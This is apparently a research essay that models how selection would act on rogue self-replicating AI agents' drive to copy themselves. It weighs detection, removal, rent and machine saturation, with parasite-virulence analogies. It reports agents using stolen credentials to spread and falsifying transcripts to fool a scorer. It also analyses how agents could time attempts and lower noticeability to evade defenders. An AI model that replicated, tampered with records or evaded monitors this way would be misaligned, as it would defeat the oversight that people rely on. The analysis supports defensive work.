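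Defenders can raise u by changing their procedures. According to the news site CyberScoop, OpenAI now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves the problem. The intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes any day of the week. Faster removal also gives a detected copy less time to make more copies.

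Once OpenAI acted, L was close to the size of the whole population. The company owned the machines and controlled the weights, so it could shut down every agent that used the model family. It missed one version at first, then found it and shut it down on July 29. That version had little traffic, which fits the idea that quieter agents last longer, though this is only one case.

Hugging Face had much less control over the agents. It cut them off from its systems on July 13, two days after they first ran code there, but OpenAI didn't stop the tests until July 20. That day, the two companies found that the same stolen credentials and outside account appeared in both their investigations. When agents are spread across many owners' machines, L depends partly on whether the owners compare their findings.

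It can also be hard to tell what caused a loss. A large fraction of the agents stopped at about the same time early on July 12, before Hugging Face cut them off, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. An observer who assumed defenders had removed them would overestimate the detection hazard, the part of the loss rate due to agents being noticed and removed.

Records may also be unreliable. The same investigators found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and all the falsification the investigators saw was small in scale. More extensive tampering could lower q and make it harder to measure.

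The tests ran without some of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its released products. OpenAI states that those safeguards would have detected the incident. If so, q could be higher for agents that run inside a developer's normal product. Someone running a stolen or downloaded model could leave such safeguards out.

### Hidden clusters

The known cases include only agents that somebody eventually noticed, so they probably overstate how easy rogue agents are to detect. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the developer also controlled the agents and could stop them, so we can't infer from those cases what u would be for copies that run on strangers' machines.

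METR argued in its 2024 analysis of rogue replication that authorities would find it impractical to shut down agents running on hidden computer clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites METR's work, considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster. It also cites a RAND report that explores countermeasures as extreme as shutting down the global internet. Such measures might raise u, but few governments would accept the damage.

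Divided ownership is another obstacle to removal. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) points out that agents spread across many locations have no single off switch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown across everyone's systems. Both points suggest that u and L would be lower in the wild than inside OpenAI.

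The forum post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* argues that eradicating a fully adaptable agent would cost too much, because it "only needs to persist in one place to spread again". A single copy can start a lasting lineage only if its copying rate, b, exceeds its loss rate, d, and even then the lineage can die out early. With constant rates and independent losses, the chance that it eventually dies out is d/b. If b is 0.33, that chance is 15% when d is 0.05 and 76% when d is 0.25. Defenders who can't find the last copy could still eradicate the agent by keeping d above b.

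Skeptics of METR's argument reply that agents need computing power, and governments can police its sale. A lineage also leaves more traces as it runs more copies and those copies do more work. METR's supporters answer that large numbers of suitable chips are already spread around the world untracked, that some sellers barely check their customers' identities, and that strict rules in one country would not stop sellers in others. They add that a population divided into many independent groups could survive the loss of any one group, which amounts to a low L.

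Both sides could be right, because they mostly address different stages. METR's argument is about removing a cluster that is already running, while controls on sales take effect when a lineage tries to expand. A refused sale lowers f, and a suspicious purchase that investigators trace to the buyer adds to the loss rate. Hidden copies might therefore be almost impossible to eradicate but unable to multiply quickly.

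Searches for running clusters affect all types of agent about equally, whereas sales controls select most strongly against the most eager copiers, because they try to buy most often. Sales controls don't affect agents that break into machines instead of paying for them. For those agents, selection against a stronger drive depends on whether the machines' owners notice the break-ins.

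## When a stronger drive pays

A copying attempt may add a new copy to a lineage, but it may also lead defenders to copies that were already running. Selection favors a stronger drive to replicate when the average gain per attempt is larger than the average loss.

### Gains and losses per attempt

If new copies start work at once, an agent that makes a attempts a day has a copying rate of a × f and a loss rate of h + a × q × u × L. (As before, f is an attempt's chance of success, h the background loss, q the chance of notice, u the chance that notice leads to removal, and L the linked removals.) Subtracting the losses from the gains gives

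r = a × (f − q × u × L) − h

so one more attempt raises the growth rate only if

f > q × u × L

In an invented example, f is 1% and q × u is 0.3%, so a thousand attempts produce ten new copies and three removals. If each removal takes out one copy, the lineage gains seven copies overall, but if each takes out five, it loses 15 and ends up with five fewer than it started with. The lineage breaks even when L, the number of copies lost per removal, is about 3.3.

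The selection coefficient, s, is the number of extra attempts multiplied by the bracket. If a variant makes 12 attempts a day and the resident makes 10, s is +0.014 a day when L is 1 and −0.010 a day when L is 5. The background loss cancels out because it is the same for both types.

The same agent can fall on either side of the rule in different surroundings. Palisade Research's Qwen agents succeeded in 33% of attempts on machines that were all vulnerable. With L at 4, a stronger drive would pay such an agent unless defenders removed a copy after more than about 8% of attempts. If only one machine in 100 were vulnerable, f would be 0.33% and the threshold would drop to about 0.08%. (This assumes that failed attempts on sound machines are as noticeable as the others.)

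The sign can also change as a lineage grows. If a tenth of a lineage always depends on the same account, L reaches 3.3 at 33 copies. In the example with an f of 1%, extra attempts help the lineage until it reaches that size and hurt it once it grows larger.

A setup delay makes the rule stricter because it reduces how much new copies add to growth, but not how much removals subtract from it. With the two-day delay from the earlier example, f must exceed about 2.2 times q × u × L for one more attempt to raise growth.

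The rule also assumes that free machines remain, because near saturation a new copy needs a machine that another copy has lost. L counts only the lineage's own losses, not copies removed from other lineages.

### The next attempt

The rule uses the f and q of the next attempt, which can differ greatly from the averages. An agent that has used up the easy targets might have succeeded in 3.3% of its attempts so far but have a 1% chance of succeeding on the next.

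Alarms that respond to patterns have a similar effect on q. In the earlier example of a monitor with a daily threshold, going from 10 attempts a day to 12 raised the chance of an alarm from about 5% to about 16%. Each of the two extra attempts therefore added more than 5 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.5 for the first ten. With u at 0.6 and L at 1, each extra attempt loses about 0.03 copies, which cancels nearly all of the gain from an f of 3.3%. Someone who used the average q would wrongly conclude that the extra attempts produced a large net gain.

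### A model with diminishing returns

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the copying rate rises with the square root of drive, while the detection hazard rises in proportion to it:

b = 0.4√p and d = 0.05 + 0.1p, per day

Quadrupling the effort then doubles the number of new copies but quadruples the losses from detection.

| Drive (p) | b | d | r | r if detection doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
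| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 9 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.25 | −0.65 |

Growth peaks where a little more drive adds as much to b as to d. The slope of b is 0.2/√p and the slope of d is 0.1, so the peak is at p = 4. A variant with p = 4 has s = +0.10 a day against a resident with p = 1. A variant with p = 9 has s = −0.10 a day against a resident with p = 4, and s = 0 against a resident with p = 1.

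If the detection term doubles to 0.2p, the peak falls to p = 1. Raising p from 1 to 4 now gives s = −0.20, so the agents with the stronger drive die out.

If the detection term is c × p, the best level of drive is p = (0.2/c)², so doubling c cuts it to a quarter. The outbreak still grows at that level until c reaches 0.8, eight times its original value, when the best level of drive is a sixteenth of the resident's. In this model, better detection therefore selects for agents that copy less, long before it stops the outbreak. The exact numbers depend on the square root, which nobody has tested for AI agents.

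Selection is weak near the peak. A variant with 20% more drive than a resident at p = 1 has s = +0.018 and doubles its odds in about 38 days. A 20% increase from p = 4 gives s = −0.004. An s close to zero could therefore mean that drive makes no difference to growth, or that the resident's drive is already close to the best level.

Growth peaks because the gains from a stronger drive level off while the losses keep rising. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* gives the equivalent rule for parasites. If the benefits of harming the host level off, evolution should lead to an intermediate level of harm, but if they accelerate, it should lead to the maximum. In the model, if copying rose in proportion to drive (b = 0.4p), each unit of drive would add 0.3 a day to growth until the agent ran out of working time. Growth can still peak earlier if losses rise more and more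 steeply with drive. For example, with b = 0.4p and d = 0.05 + 0.1p², growth is highest at p = 2.

### The trade-off theory of virulence

Biologists faced a similar problem when they asked why parasites harm their hosts as much as they do. A parasite that multiplies faster inside its host may infect more new hosts per day, but it may also kill its host sooner and so have less time to spread. If the gain in new infections levels off as the parasite multiplies faster, an intermediate level of harm, or virulence, does best. Anderson and May (1982) proposed this explanation, which became known as trade-off theory, in *Coevolution of hosts and parasites*. They called the earlier textbook claim that successful parasites evolve to be harmless unsupported.

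The usual measure of success in this theory is R0, the number of new infections that one case causes when everyone else is susceptible. It equals the rate of new infections divided by the rate at which infections end, so it corresponds to b/d for agents. *Death is overrated* (Kennedy, 2023) explains that in the simplest models, the strain with the highest R0 displaces the others once the disease reaches equilibrium. In a growing outbreak, speed also matters, and the strain with the highest r gains share. In the illustrative model above, b/d peaks at p = 0.5, whereas r peaks at p = 4. Results from long-established diseases may therefore understate how much drive a young outbreak would favor.

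The classic case is myxoma virus, which Australia released to control rabbits. The original strain killed nearly every rabbit it infected, often within 20 days, according to ISEMPH, a society for evolutionary medicine. *A Simulation Model of the Population Dynamics and Evolution of Myxomatosis* (Dwyer, Levin and Buttel, 1990) recounts how virulence declined to an intermediate level within a few years. Meanwhile the rabbits became more resistant, and decades later virulence began rising again in some areas. The best level of virulence for the virus depends on its hosts, so it shifts when they change. For rogue agents, the equivalent would be a shift in the best level of drive as defenders improve.

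HIV provides better numbers, because researchers could measure both sides of the trade-off. Without treatment, the amount of virus in a patient's blood stays fairly steady for years, but this level differs up to a thousandfold between patients. Fraser, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2007), in *Variation in HIV-1 set-point viral load*, estimated how long the symptom-free stage lasts from 123 men in Amsterdam, and how often the virus passes to a partner from couples in Zambia. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of people infected during that stage:

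| Viral copies per ml | Years without symptoms | Infections per year | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.6 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 9.7 | 0.132 | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 4.9 | 0.279 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.1 | 0.313 | 0.7 |

Between 100,000 and 1,000,000 copies, the infection rate barely rises while the duration more than halves. Fraser and colleagues put the best level at about 33,000 copies. They observed averages close to that level, about 23,000 in the Dutch group and 55,000 in the Zambian one.

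Closeness to the optimum doesn't prove that selection produced it. The two halves of the calculation came from different populations, and in 2007 nobody had shown convincingly that viral load passes from one patient to the next. Later work has strengthened the case for selection. *Attenuation of HIV severity by slightly deleterious mutations* (Longley, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports that, by most estimates, the virus's own genes account for 20–40% of the variation in viral load. It also cites *A transmission-virulence evolutionary trade-off explains attenuation of HIV-1 in Uganda* (Blanquart, Grabowski and colleagues, 2016), which attributes a decline in viral loads over two decades to adaptation toward the optimum.

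### Doubts about the trade-off

Beyond a few such cases, there is little evidence for the trade-off. In *Challenging the trade-off model for the evolution of virulence*, Ebert and Bull found little theoretical justification and no empirical evidence for a popular proposal based on the theory, that measures to reduce transmission would also make diseases milder. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, agree that demonstrations of the trade-off are surprisingly uncommon. Few experiments measure the quantities in the theory, such as the host's death rate or the rate of transmission.

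Defenders of the theory answer that the right experiments are hard to do, so a lack of demonstrations doesn't show that the trade-off is unimportant. Cressler and colleagues trace this reply to a 2009 review by Samuel Alizon and colleagues. The reply is reasonable, but defenders could also use it to dismiss any negative result. Alizon and Michalakis (2015), in *Adaptive virulence evolution*, concede that when a study finds no trade-off between two traits, a supporter can always say that the trade-off involves a third.

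They recommend measuring the parasite's success over its whole life cycle at each level of virulence, instead of looking for a trade-off between two parts of that cycle. The same advice would apply to experiments on agents. If agents with a stronger drive to replicate get caught more often, that is one disadvantage of the drive. To learn whether a stronger drive is an advantage overall, researchers would need to measure the growth rate r at several values of p.

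Kennedy argues that detection often limits virulence more than death does, though biologists have often focused on death. People who feel or look ill stay at home, or others avoid them, so they infect fewer people. Death is too rare in most human diseases to hold virulence back. If it were the main limit, a common cold virus could evolve to kill about 1% of the people it infected if that increased its transmission by roughly 1%, but none has.

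If a five-day infection starts causing people to stay home for one of those days, it loses a fifth of its opportunities to spread. It then has to spread at least 25% faster on the other four days to make up the loss. (Kennedy gives this as 20%, measured against the new rate.) In the human and animal studies that Kennedy reviews, detection reduced the pathogen's fitness as much as killing roughly 20–80% of hosts would. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, for example, people with flu-like illness cut their daily contacts by 75%.

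This is the closest biological match to the sign rule, because the variant spreads only if it gains more from extra transmission than it loses to extra detection. Kennedy also notes that detection does less harm to the variant if much of the spread happens before anyone could notice the infection. Slow removal would help eager agents in the same way. Myxoma is an exception to Kennedy's argument, since it killed most of its hosts and their behavior made little difference. These studies show only that detection can do enough harm to shape evolution, and they can't be used to estimate q or u for software.

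### When drive and visibility come apart

The trade-off theory assumes that a parasite can't increase its transmission without a disadvantage elsewhere. *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution* describes a trade-off as a constraint that forces one trait to change with another. Without that constraint, a virus could evolve to spread faster, kill fewer hosts and last longer in each. In a virus the constraint has a physical basis, because multiplying inside the host causes both its spread and the harm it does.

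An AI agent may have no such constraint, because it can decide when and where to try. It can put extra effort into choosing each attempt more carefully as well as into making more attempts. A variant with p = 1.2 that made 12 attempts a day instead of 10 would have the same losses as the resident if its chance of being noticed fell by a sixth, from 0.5% to about 0.42% per attempt. In the illustrative model, if the chance of being noticed fell in inverse proportion to drive, the loss rate would stay constant and growth would rise with p until the agent ran out of working time.

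Timing alone can reverse the sign of s. Suppose that f is always 1%, and that q × u × L is 2% on half of all days and 0.2% on the other half. An agent that makes ten attempts every day gains an average of 0.10 copies a day and loses 0.11. An agent that can tell the two kinds of day apart, and makes 20 attempts on each low-risk day and none on the others, also gains 0.10 but loses only 0.02. If a stronger drive leads both agents to make 20% more attempts, growth falls by 0.002 a day for the first and rises by 0.016 for the second.

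The models in David Rein's test at Anthropic did little better than chance at this judgment. For agents like those, more copying would probably have meant proportionately more exposure, but even a modest gain in judgment would weaken the link between the drive to replicate and visibility.

Caution slows replication, because an agent can't copy itself while it is checking a target. In a growing outbreak, a lineage that pauses for two weeks while its rivals grow at 0.25 a day falls behind them by a factor of about 33. So the trade-off may persist in a different form, with agents giving up speed for safety. Alizon and Michalakis similarly warn that drawbacks can go unnoticed when they affect traits that nobody measured.

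Pressure from defenders would also favor agents that are harder to notice. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry cites an argument by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that any imperfect attempt to contain evolving AI selects for the ability to get around it, just as antibiotics select for resistance. In the illustrative model, this could later favor more drive as well. With the detection term at 0.2p, a resident at p = 1 is already at the peak and gains nothing from more drive. A variant that was half as noticeable at the same level of drive would have s = +0.10. Once it had taken over, the peak would be back at p = 4, and a variant with more drive could gain another +0.10. This requires copies to differ in how noticeable they are and to pass the difference on to their own copies.

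### What each view of selection requires

Writers on AI and evolution disagree about which traits selection would favor, and much of the disagreement comes down to assumptions about these quantities.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection because they vary, pass on traits to their successors and differ in how well they spread. He expects selection to favor selfish AIs. Most of his argument concerns competition between companies and between militaries, and the selfishness he predicts includes deception and power-seeking as well as self-propagation. But his point about rule-breaking applies directly to rogue agents. An agent willing to break a rule has more options than one that never would, so it does better whenever it can gain by breaking the rule unnoticed.

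By this argument, selection favors a stronger drive to replicate only if f exceeds q × u × L for the extra attempts. In the illustrative model, the detection term must be below 0.2p for the peak to lie above the resident's level of drive. The point about options also requires that the agent can tell when using an option is worth the risk. An agent that often misjudged the risk would do better with the stricter rule.

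Hendrycks also expects selection to act quickly, since many generations of AIs could pass within minutes. Rogue agents that have to set themselves up on new machines would be much slower. Guan and colleagues' worm produced about five generations a week. At that rate, 100 generations would take about four and a half months, which is fast by biological standards but leaves defenders time to respond.

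In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that it matters who controls reproduction. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they leave, yet most breeds are docile because breeders stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are in a similar position as long as people decide which ones to copy. They agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could make AIs selfish and dangerous if the AIs "went feral" and copied themselves without supervision.

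Under the sign rule, a lineage is domesticated when q × u × L is large. A developer that finds one model copying itself can withdraw every instance of it. If L is 1,000, selection favors a stronger drive only when q × u is below 0.1%, even for an agent whose attempts always succeed. A lineage goes feral as u and L fall. The distinction is therefore a matter of degree, and a domesticated lineage could become feral as it spread to more owners' machines.

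Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that with openly available models, control over copying is already spread among many users. Boudry answers that these users are still breeders, even if their tastes differ. This seems right for models that people choose to download, but it is little reassurance about agents that install themselves. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), a summary for general readers, Boudry saw no sign that anyone was about to create truly Darwinian AIs. In the later post on the brooms, he accepts that a feral release will plausibly happen at some point, by accident or by design, and predicts an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

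Boudry and Friederich add that intelligent agents might direct their own evolution. An agent that could estimate its gains and losses per attempt might write the best level of drive into its copies' instructions. Drive could then reach that level within a generation or two, leaving hardly any differences for selection to act on. Sharing traits between lineages would have a similar effect, since a useful trait no longer gives its first owners an advantage once everyone has it. In both cases, s could be close to zero while the drive to replicate rose throughout the population.

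Turtel, in *Darwin's LLMs*, suggests a third view: selection would favor escaped AIs that use few resources and replicate slowly, because this helps them avoid triggering an investigation. If slow copying means a weaker drive, this requires q × u × L to exceed f for the resident's last few attempts. In the illustrative model, the detection term would have to be above 0.2p. At 0.4p, for instance, the peak is at p = 0.25, and a variant with a quarter of the resident's drive would have s = +0.10.

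Turtel supports the prediction with the claim that viruses tend toward lower lethality. This is close to the old view that Anderson and May rejected. The myxoma virus settled at an intermediate lethality instead of becoming harmless. The prediction would be safer if it rested on the losses from detection.

Turtel also expects escaped AIs to copy themselves whenever they safely can, which would combine a strong drive with good timing. Such an agent might make no attempts for weeks and then several in a day. Its low profile would come from a small q, and it could spread where both an eager but careless agent and a truly reluctant one would decline.

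## Paying for computing power and running out of machines

In the examples so far, the next copy always had a machine to run on, and the machine cost nothing. An agent that rents its computing power has to earn the rent first, which takes time it could have spent copying itself. An agent that breaks into machines pays no rent, but it can run out of machines to break into.

### An agent on a budget

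Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent divides its working time between paid work and copying itself. The share spent on copying is φ, and the agent's drive p is its φ divided by the resident's φ. If it spent all its time on paid work, it would earn $60 a day. It pays $30 a day to rent its machine. Each new copy costs $100, which covers a deposit and the rent until the copy can support itself. If the agent spent all its time copying and had unlimited money, it would make 0.5 copies a day.

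The agent's time limits it to 0.5φ copies a day. Its money sets a second limit. It earns 60 × (1 − φ) dollars a day and has 30 − 60φ left after rent, which pays for 0.3 − 0.6φ copies. Its copying rate is the smaller of the two:

b = min(0.5φ, 0.3 − 0.6φ)

| Time spent copying (φ) | Limit from time | Limit from money | Copies per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
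| 27% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

An agent copies itself fastest when it spends 27% of its time copying (φ = 27%), where the limits set by time and money meet. An agent that spends less time copying has money left over, while one that spends more can't pay for all the copies it has time to make. Above 50%, it can't pay for its own computing power.

The same increase in drive can therefore help or hurt a variant. If the resident spends 20% of its time copying, a variant with p = 1.2 spends 24%, makes 0.12 copies a day instead of 0.10, and has s = +0.02 when losses are equal. If the resident spends 30%, the variant spends 36% and makes 0.084 copies a day instead of 0.12, so s is −0.036 even though no defender has noticed the variant.

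Dividing the labour between copies wouldn't raise the peak. If some only earned money and others only replicated, and they pooled the money, the lineage would face the same two limits, with φ as the average across its copies.

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* puts the price of a GPU at $1 an hour and argues that replication becomes something like an exponential process once an agent can continuously earn that much. But an agent has to earn somewhat more than its rent for its lineage to grow. In the example, an agent that could earn exactly $30 a day would survive but never afford a copy. At a loss rate of 0.05 a day, it would need to be able to earn about $39 a day, and spend a tenth of its time copying, just to replace the copies its lineage loses. Above that level, growth does compound, as the post argues, because each new copy pays for itself.

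### What a copy costs to rent

The rent depends mostly on how much memory the model needs. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide to running a new open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, gives 20.5–24.7 GB for versions that store each weight in about four bits, and 40.5 GB for an eight-bit version. The text the model is working on takes up more memory. The smaller four-bit versions fit on a graphics card with 24 GB, and the eight-bit version on one with 48 GB.

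The largest open-weight models need far more hardware. MiniMax-M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, according to Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (2026). At four bits each, the weights alone take up about 1,370 GB, which requires 18 GPUs with 80 GB each.

Rental prices for a single card vary widely. The H100, a common 80 GB data-center GPU, rented for $2.95 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The RTX PRO 6000, a 96 GB card, typically rented for $1.38–1.46 an hour in mid-November, according to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*. The table's prices for smaller cards are among the lowest listed on December 3 in the *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index*. The last column applies each rent to the invented agent that can earn $60 a day, at the φ that gives it the most copies.

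| Card | Price per hour | Price per day | Most copies per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 GB, lowest listings | $0.16–0.27 | $4–6 | 0.25 |
| 48 GB, lowest listings | $0.33–0.53 | $8–13 | 0.21–0.24 |
| RTX PRO 6000, 96 GB | $1.38–1.46 | $33–35 | 0.11–0.12 |
| H100, 80 GB | $2.95 | $71 | 0 |

This agent would go broke on an H100 even if it never copied itself. Its finances look much better on a cheap card, but it might not earn $60 a day with the smaller model that fits on one. The lowest listed prices may also be hard to get. The same index lists an H200, a more powerful GPU, at $0.50 an hour, while EconoTimes puts the going rate at $6.88.

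Rental prices vary even for one type of GPU. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two figures come from different samples, but a gap of that size would matter to an agent with thin margins.

A change in price can reverse selection on drive. Take a resident that spends 25% of its time copying and a variant that spends 30%, with the other numbers as before:

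| Rent per day | Resident's copies per day | Variant's copies per day | s per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.125 | 0.150 | +0.025 |
| $30 | 0.125 | 0.120 | −0.005 |
| $40 | 0.050 | 0.020 | −0.030 |

At $20, both types have money to spare, so the one that tries harder to replicate makes more copies. At $40, both are short of money, and the extra effort only reduces income.

### Stolen machines

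The owner of a stolen machine pays for the hardware and electricity, so each further infection costs the attacker nothing, as Guan and colleagues point out. The second limit in the example then no longer applies, and the copying rate rises with φ, reaching 0.5 a day at φ = 100%. A stronger drive is an advantage until the agent runs out of working time, unless losses from detection exceed the gains first.

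A lineage that steals machines and copies itself full-time would outgrow the best renting lineage unless it lost at least 0.36 more of its copies per day, assuming that capturing a machine takes no longer than renting one. Its losses could well be higher, because a rental company expects its GPUs to be busy, but the owner of a stolen machine may notice that it has become slow, hot or expensive to run.

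Losing machines to owners who notice the load leaves s unchanged, because the load comes from running the model, not from copying it. A shortage of money lowers s because it mainly hurts eager copiers, which have given up time they could have used to earn.

A stolen machine also needs enough memory to hold the model. If it has enough ordinary memory but no suitable GPU, the model may run too slowly to be of much use, as with the TV boxes. Copies on weak machines can run their reasoning on stronger ones, as in Guan and colleagues' worm, but the number of GPUs still limits how much the population can do.

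The generation time can't be shorter than the time it takes to transfer the model, however strong the agent's drive to replicate. The full eight-bit download of Qwen4 is 62.3 GB, according to Unsloth. Transferring it takes about 83 minutes at 100 megabits per second and 14 hours at 10. A four-bit MiniMax-M4 would take 30 hours at 100 megabits per second.

### When free machines run short

Every copy occupies a machine that other copies can no longer use, so as the population grows, more attempts to replicate reach machines that already have a copy. At saturation, nearly all usable machines are occupied, and a new copy needs a machine that another copy has lost.

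The illustrative model with diminishing returns, in which b = 0.4√p and d = 0.05 + 0.1p, can include this effect. Let F be the share of usable machines that are still free, and multiply the copying rate by F:

r = 0.4√p × F − (0.05 + 0.1p)

This assumes that copies pick targets at random, can't evict one another, and leave a usable machine behind when they are removed.

A resident with p = 1 grows until its copying just replaces its losses. This happens when 0.4 × F = 0.15, which leaves 37.5% of machines free. A variant with p = 4 then makes 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.30 copies a day and loses 0.45, so it declines at 0.15 a day. When machines were plentiful, the same variant grew faster than the resident by 0.10 a day.

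The selection coefficient turns negative well before all the machines are occupied. For these two types, s = 0.4F − 0.3, which reaches zero when F is 75%. At that point only a quarter of the machines are occupied, and the resident is still growing at 0.15 a day.

In an outbreak that starts on 1% of machines, this takes about 15 days. By then the odds of a rare variant with p = 4 have risen to 2.7 times their starting value. They fall back to their starting value around day 27 and then halve about every five days. If the outbreak starts on 0.01% of machines, the variant gains for 33 days, and its odds peak at nearly 17 times their starting value. In either outbreak, selection would appear to favor a strong drive in an early sample and to disfavor it in a late one.

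At saturation, the type with the highest ratio b/d wins, because it can hold steady with the fewest free machines. A resident type at steady state leaves a share F = d/b of machines free. A rare variant can grow there only if its own b × F exceeds its own d, so its b/d must be higher than the resident's.

| Drive (p) | r with all machines free | b/d with all machines free | r in a population settled at p = 1 |
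|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.183 | 2.83 | +0.006 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 1.78 | −0.15 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 1.26 | −0.50 |

The ratio is highest at p = 0.5, an eighth of the drive that does best when all machines are free. But selection toward that level is very weak. A variant with p = 0.5 would need almost four months to double its odds against a resident with p = 1, whereas one with p = 9 would almost disappear within two weeks. Saturation would quickly remove the variants with the strongest drive to replicate and then have little effect for a long time.

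### The reversal in bacterial viruses

Biologists have watched selection change sign in this way. According to Cressler and colleagues, theorists had predicted that virulence would be highest early in an epidemic and fall as uninfected hosts became scarce. Berngruber, Froissart and colleagues tested the prediction in *Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics* (2013), using two forms of phage λ, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*.

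The ordinary form of the virus mostly inserts its DNA into the bacterium's genome and lies dormant there, so it multiplies when the bacterium divides. A mutant with a single mutation in one protein bursts its host more often, killing it and releasing new viruses to infect other bacteria. A bacterium carrying either form is immune to both, like a machine that no other copy of the agent can take.

The researchers ran eight continuous cultures, each starting with equal numbers of bacteria infected with the two forms, and took samples every hour. In four cultures about 1% of the bacteria were infected at the start, and in the other four nearly all were. The researchers used fluorescent markers to distinguish the two forms, and swapped the markers in half of the cultures to rule out an effect of the markers themselves.

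In the cultures that started with 1% of the bacteria infected, the virus reached nearly all of them within about ten hours. The mutant became more common relative to the ordinary form for the first seven hours, then less common. In the cultures that started almost fully infected, the mutant declined relative to the ordinary form from the beginning. In a second experiment with six cultures, starting at 1%, 10% and 99% infected, the mutant's peak was lower when more bacteria were infected at the start. The illustrative model for agents also gives a higher peak for the outbreak that starts smaller.

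Benhamou, Blanquart and colleagues (*Evolution of virulence in emerging epidemics*, 2024) later fitted a refined model to the first experiment. Once nearly all bacteria were infected, the mutant's s was −0.0093 per hour, or about −0.22 per day. In their model, the size of this disadvantage equals the extra rate at which the mutant kills its host bacteria. With no uninfected bacteria left to infect, bursting a host brought no gain to offset that loss.

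Their analysis also shows a limit of the b/d rule. They estimated R0, the virus's counterpart of b/d, at 2.20 for the mutant and 1.48 for the ordinary form, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. By that measure the mutant should have won in the long run, yet it lost. The ordinary form copes better when uninfected bacteria run out, because it can multiply along with its host without infecting new ones.

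The b/d rule holds only if every new copy needs a free machine that the agent has to find. That condition could fail if, for example, a company cloned a server without knowing that a copy was running on it. The version of the rule based on holding steady with the fewest free machines applies whether or not that condition is met.

The virus experiment also shows that the choice of sample can mislead. Late in the experiment, the ratio of mutant to non-mutant was 4.6 times as high among free-floating viruses as among infected bacteria, because the mutant released more viruses per infected bacterium. Similarly, eager agents make more copying attempts per running copy, so someone who estimated the mix of agents from intercepted attempts instead of running copies would overestimate the share of eager ones.

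The experiment is good evidence that scarcity can reverse selection on a transmission trait within hours. We can't infer from it when the reversal would come for agents, because the cultures were well mixed and nobody was specifically hunting for infected bacteria.

### Whether agents would run out of machines

An exponential outbreak would reach the limits of a very large pool of machines fairly soon. Millions of GPUs of the kinds Guan and colleagues used have shipped over the past four years. At a growth rate of 0.25 a day, a lineage would grow from one copy to a million in 55 days, and it would use up a pool ten times as large only nine days later. If it doubled once a week, it would take about 20 weeks to reach a million copies.

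But it would have to keep up that pace through 20 doublings while defenders did nothing new. Many of those GPUs would also be out of its reach. Worldwide saturation therefore seems unlikely unless the agents are very hard to remove.

Saturation of a single network is much easier to imagine. A copy's chance of spreading depends on what share of the machines it can reach are free, and Guan and colleagues' worm was already running short of easy targets after about five days. In a company where most of the vulnerable machines are occupied, selection would favor copies with a weaker drive to replicate. Copies that escaped to a fresh network would start the growth phase again, and selection there would favor a stronger drive. Both kinds could persist for a long time, depending on how often copies cross between networks.

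Patching machines has the same effect on the sign of s as crowding, because a copying agent can't use a patched machine or an occupied one. In the illustrative model, s turns negative for the p = 4 variant once a quarter of the machines are patched or occupied. Something similar happened to the viruses in Berngruber and colleagues' second experiment, where resistant bacteria spread after about 40 hours in five of the six cultures and the share of infected bacteria fell.

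Newly discovered software flaws have the opposite effect, because they make patched machines usable again. Guan and colleagues' worm read published advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after its language model had been trained. A steady supply of new flaws could keep a population from ever settling, and an eager variant would regain its advantage each time the share of free machines rose above 75%.

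Agents might also take machines from one another, which phage λ can hardly ever do. Suppose the p = 4 variant can displace a resident copy, but succeeds less often than it would on a free machine. If it succeeds 30% as often, its numbers hold steady in the population that settled at p = 1. At 50%, it grows by 0.10 a day, as fast as it gained on the resident when all machines were free. Saturation would then favor agents that fight for occupied machines, and the b/d rule would no longer predict which variant wins.

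A shortage in the rental market raises prices or creates waiting lists, and it can happen without rogue agents causing it. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes on-demand capacity as sold out for every type of GPU in early 2026. The market may have been loosening by late November, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden surplus. Agents that rent could therefore face a shortage one season and a surplus the next, and s could change sign with the rent, as in the example above.

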